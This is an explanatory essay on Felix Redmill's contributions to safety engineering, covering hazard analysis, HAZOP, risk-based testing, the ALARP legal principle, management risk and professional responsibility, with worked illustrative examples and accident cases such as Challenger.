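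*Exploring subjectivity in hazard analysis* (Redmill, 2002) examines how subjectivity affects the numbers in the third stage, including those from fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its camera and its radar both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given journey. Multiplying the two gives 1 in a million. But if the same snow can cover both sensors, the true chance may be much closer to 1 in 1,000. The result depends mostly on the analyst's decision to treat the two failures as independent.

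### Finding hazards with HAZOP

People can estimate a hazard's likelihood only after they have identified the hazard. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a method from the chemical industry that teams use to search for hazards, and Redmill helped to explain its use on computer systems. He published a conference paper in 1995 with a guideline for such studies, and then a 248-page book, *System Safety* (Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur, 1999).

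The publisher's description of the HAZOP book says that many industries did not know the technique and that those using it often did so incorrectly. The publisher had a commercial interest in saying this, but the contents suggest that Redmill and his two co-writers took it seriously. The book has separate chapters on the person who initiates the study, the choice of team, planning, running the meeting, and recording and following up the results. As in his project method, Redmill paid as much attention to who does the work as to the technique.

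The team works from a representation of the design, such as a diagram of the data passing between its parts. For each data flow, the team combines attributes such as value and timing with guide words such as "no", "more", "early" and "late". Each combination suggests a deviation from the designer's intention, and the team asks whether it could happen and what would follow.

As an illustration (not taken from the book), consider the distance to an obstacle, which a car's camera unit sends to its brake controller. The team applies the guide word "late":

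- **Deviation:** the distance arrives half a second late.
- **Cause:** the camera unit's processor is busy saving video.
- **Consequence:** at 50 km/h the car travels another seven metres before it starts to brake, and may hit a pedestrian.
- **Action:** the camera designer must find the longest possible delay and report back. The software designer must consider putting a time on each message, so that the controller can reject old ones and warn the driver.

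Checking each part alone could miss the problem in this example, because no part has broken. The camera measures the distance correctly, and the controller responds correctly to the message it receives. The proposed action also needs review. If the controller rejects a late message, it has no distance to use, so the team has to consider the guide word "no".

In 1993, an airliner overran a runway in Warsaw after landing in a crosswind on a wet surface. McDermid, Thomas and Redmill describe how the pilots could not engage reverse thrust because only one landing gear was touching the runway, so the aircraft's logic still treated it as airborne. A HAZOP team might have found this problem by asking what would happen if the "on the ground" signal came late. But the method can't guarantee that, because someone on the team has to think of a crosswind landing.

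The book also applies HAZOP beyond software, with a chapter on human-centred systems. Iain Johnstone reviewed it for the *Hazards Forum Newsletter* and highly recommended it. He found useful guidance in it beyond that in Interim Defence Standard 00-58, the Ministry of Defence's document on the technique.

### Deciding what to test

The hazards a team finds can also guide its testing. The index entry *Felix Redmill* lists his two articles on risk-based testing, "Exploring risk-based testing and its implications" (2004) and "Theory and practice of risk-based testing" (2005), both in the journal *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability*.

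In a simple version of the method, the testers score each function for likelihood and consequence, multiply the two scores, and divide their time in proportion to the results. The table illustrates this with invented scores from 1 to 5 and 72 hours of testing time.

| Function | Likelihood | Consequence | Product | Hours, using both scores | Hours, using consequence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
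| Decide when to brake | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Warn the driver | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 24 |
| Save the driver's settings | 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 8 |

With both scores, the warning gets almost as much time as the braking decision. But the scores are rough. A death scores only five times as high as a lost seat position, so the testers should treat the hours as a starting point for discussion.

The likelihood score is the harder one to defend. McDermid, Thomas and Redmill point out that older electromechanical control systems mostly failed at random, as parts wore out, so engineers could estimate how often they would fail. Software fails systematically, which means that a fault produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody can work out the probability of failure accurately or with high confidence. If the testers do not trust their likelihood scores at all, they can use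 consequence alone, as in the last column. This moves ten hours to the braking decision, but it ignores useful evidence, such as whether a function is new or has failed before.

Risk-based testing cannot make a program free of faults, however testers divide their time. The three engineers cite studies that found between 5 and 30 faults per thousand lines of code after all testing was complete, so a program of a million lines would still have at least 5,000. Testers tend to find the large faults, which affect many inputs, and miss the obscure ones. Data on operating systems suggested that about 30% of the faults seen would each appear only once in 3,000 years of operation. The owner of one machine would probably never notice such a fault, but among 3,000 machines running continuously it would appear about once a year.

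Testers also cannot safely assume that software will work at values between those they have tested. A braking program that works at 40 and 50 km/h may have a fault that appears only at 45, whereas a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15. Redmill and his co-authors therefore wanted developers of critical systems to analyse the software's logic as well as test it.

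Risk-based testing has continued to develop, and by 2018 there were enough approaches to need classifying (Felderer, Großmann and Schieferdecker, *Recent Results on Classifying Risk-Based Testing Approaches*). Felderer and colleagues describe testers assessing risk repeatedly and using the results in every phase of testing. In the example above, a tester who found six faults in the warning function on the first morning would raise its likelihood score and spend more time testing it.

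### When a risk is low enough

Some risk remains after testing and analysis, and someone has to decide whether to spend more on reducing it. British law uses a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by an underground collapse, the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, not just slightly greater than the benefit.

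Suppose a fault in a crane's controller has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone each year, and an extra sensor would cut this to 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years the sensor would prevent 0.009 deaths on average. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £18,000. A £30,000 sensor fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company should still fit it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the same improvement required a £900,000 redesign, the cost would be 50 times the benefit and the company could probably refuse.

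The law sets no fixed ratio between these two cases. The answer also depends on the first estimate of the chances of a death. If both chances are really ten times higher, the benefit rises to £180,000 and the redesign costs only five times that, so refusing it is much harder to defend. An error of that size is quite possible when estimating the risk from a software fault.

Redmill (2010), in *ALARP Explored*, a technical report for Newcastle University, covers the ALARP principle's legal history, application and relationship to the law. He begins with how people perceive risk differently, and he treats preparing for an ALARP decision as a separate process that must come first. In the 2009 paper, he and his co-authors contrast safety requirements with ordinary ones. Engineers can make a system perform a function, but for a safety function they must also decide how much it must reduce the risk.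 They cannot spend without limit, because nobody will buy a system that costs too much.

The regulator, HSE, usually starts more simply, by telling its inspectors to make sure that companies at least follow relevant good practice, such as approved codes and recognised standards (HSE, 2025). If good practice fully meets the ALARP test, the company does not need to weigh the costs and risks explicitly, although the legal duty remains. HSE admits that good practice may not exist for some hazards or may not go far enough. For example, most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. A workshop buying a standard machine guard can therefore usually follow the code, but a company with an unusual new control system is likely to need the kind of reasoning Redmill describes.

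HSE has withdrawn its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which dealt with major-hazard sites, but it has not withdrawn the ALARP principle. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, it describes ALARP as fundamental to the work of the whole of HSE.

The company also has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. Alan Fisher, a lawyer writing in the same 2009 symposium volume as Redmill, explains that the Health and Safety at Work Act places this burden on the defendant. The Court of Appeal upheld the rule in a case that HSE had brought in 2002. Fisher doubted that it was fair once courts could send people to prison for these offences. The burden of proof gives engineers a strong reason to record the assumptions behind an ALARP decision when they make it.

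### Management as a source of risk

In *Human factors in risk analysis* (Redmill, 2002), he wrote that engineers needed to learn methods for assessing human reliability, but that these methods had flaws and did not address the risks posed by senior managers. In *Understanding the Risks Posed by Management* (Redmill, 2006), he proposed that risk analyses and safety cases should include these risks. A safety case is the argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

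His main example, in the symposium volume *Developments in Risk-based Approaches to Safety* (Redmill and Anderson, 2006), is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Richard Feynman, a physicist who took part in the investigation, found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 200 launches, or 1 in 1,000 at best, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years between accidents. Redmill says that past data supported the engineers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so even the engineers were too optimistic.

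Redmill thinks senior managers can do more harm than junior ones because their decisions affect everybody below them. A junior manager's mistake may cause a single incident, while a director's policy can make accidents more likely across the company. But the people who carry out risk analyses are usually junior or middle-level staff with little experience of company strategy. Their analyses leave out the directors and so understate the risk.

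He considers two easier remedies and finds both inadequate. Accounting guidance already required company boards to identify and manage significant risks, but managers new to the subject were unlikely to count their own decisions among them. Companies had also invested in safety culture, meaning the attitudes and behaviour of their staff. But researchers disagreed about what it was and how it affected safety, and a good culture would not by itself show that the risks from management were tolerable.

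Redmill therefore proposes describing management as a set of processes and analysing them much as engineers analyse equipment. Each process has inputs, activities, resources and an output, and relies on assumptions. Analysts would use guide words from HAZOP and ideas from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would happen next. They would have to look for hidden assumptions and state how confident they were in the results.

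In an invented example, a railway company requires one technician to repair a signal and another to test it. The analysts apply the guide word "no" to the second technician and discover that only one technician works on Sundays, so the person who made the repair also tests it. The written procedure is sound, but it depends on staffing that a manager has cut.

This seems a good way to examine a written procedure. It would work less well on a director's judgement, which may follow no written process. Redmill also concedes that a manager makes far too many decisions to analyse them all. He would let managers use the method on their own plans, preferably with an independent colleague, but a colleague may find it hard to tell a director that the plan is dangerous. The paper is a proposal for research and includes no trial of the method. The book chapter *Management Factors in Safety Cases* later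 used his argument and some of his wording, and cited him.

### The case for numbers

Engineers who favour quantified risk assessment can cite Challenger against Redmill. People noticed the disagreement at NASA because both sides had given a number, and past launches showed which was closer. If the managers had only said that the shuttle was "very safe", nobody could have checked. Judgement also makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it wants. *Assessing risk probability*, a Project Management Institute paper, warns that an assessment loses its value when its probabilities look like guesses, and offers techniques for removing subjectivity.

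Some engineers have tried to quantify the decisions discussed above. In *Making an ALARP Decision of Sufficient Testing*, Malekzadeh and Bate propose an algorithm to help testers judge when they have tested a system's worst-case timing enough. This question is narrower than whether a whole system is safe, which is probably why it suits a calculation.

Redmill's articles contain a partial reply. He accepts that analysts should reduce arbitrary judgement where they can, but objects to treating a number as more certain than the information behind it. In the 2006 paper he asks for a statement of confidence with every result, though he recognises that two analysts with the same information might state different levels of confidence. He wants guidelines to make these statements more consistent, but leaves what the guidelines should contain to future research.

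The two sides overlap because many of the numbers are themselves judgements. In *Quantifying intra organisational risks*, Anderson et al. (2014) describe a company where hundreds of engineers personally estimate probabilities. The company multiplies probability by consequence to get a risk score between 1 and 25. More than 20 years before Redmill, Strauch (1980) argued in *Risk assessment as a subjective process* that judgement and formal methods should support each other, since each can compensate for the other's limitations.

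Redmill is most convincing about new software, for which there may be no useful record of failures. His argument is weaker for a valve or a relay that thousands of companies have used for years. Even for software, analysts can record their estimates and compare them with what happens later, which would also help show whose judgement deserves confidence.

### Professional responsibility

McDermid, Thomas and Redmill argue that rules cannot cover every situation. Safety work needs people who can write good rules, people who can predict what might go wrong, and people who understand a system well enough to act when something unpredicted happens. This last ability may become more important as engineering improves, because engineers will have dealt with the predictable problems and left operators to handle the rest.

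They also criticise many safety standards for overemphasising the development process. A good process makes the evidence about a system more trustworthy, but it does not show that the system is safe. Some standards also imply that developers can claim failure rates far too low to demonstrate. Few systems are completely new, so engineers must also find evidence for older parts and for commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products. Redmill had written about the debate over COTS products in 2001 and 2004.

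The evidence has to apply to the system in its current form. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth, Australia, suffered large changes in altitude after its software mishandled faulty acceleration data. The pilots regained control. A maintenance change to the software had exposed an existing fault that had previously had no effect.

The three engineers wanted a new British professional body for system safety. They thought the existing engineering disciplines neglected the subject, that too few people had the necessary combination of skills, and that almost anyone could enter the field. The body would define the knowledge and competence its members needed, promote education, and enforce a code of conduct. A group that included all three was already discussing how to form it.

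Their argument for better training is strong, but their argument for a separate body is less complete. They give no evidence that fields with such bodies have fewer accidents, and as senior figures in system safety they had an interest in raising its status. A code of conduct might help an engineer who refuses to sign an optimistic safety case, but only if employers and customers take the code seriously.
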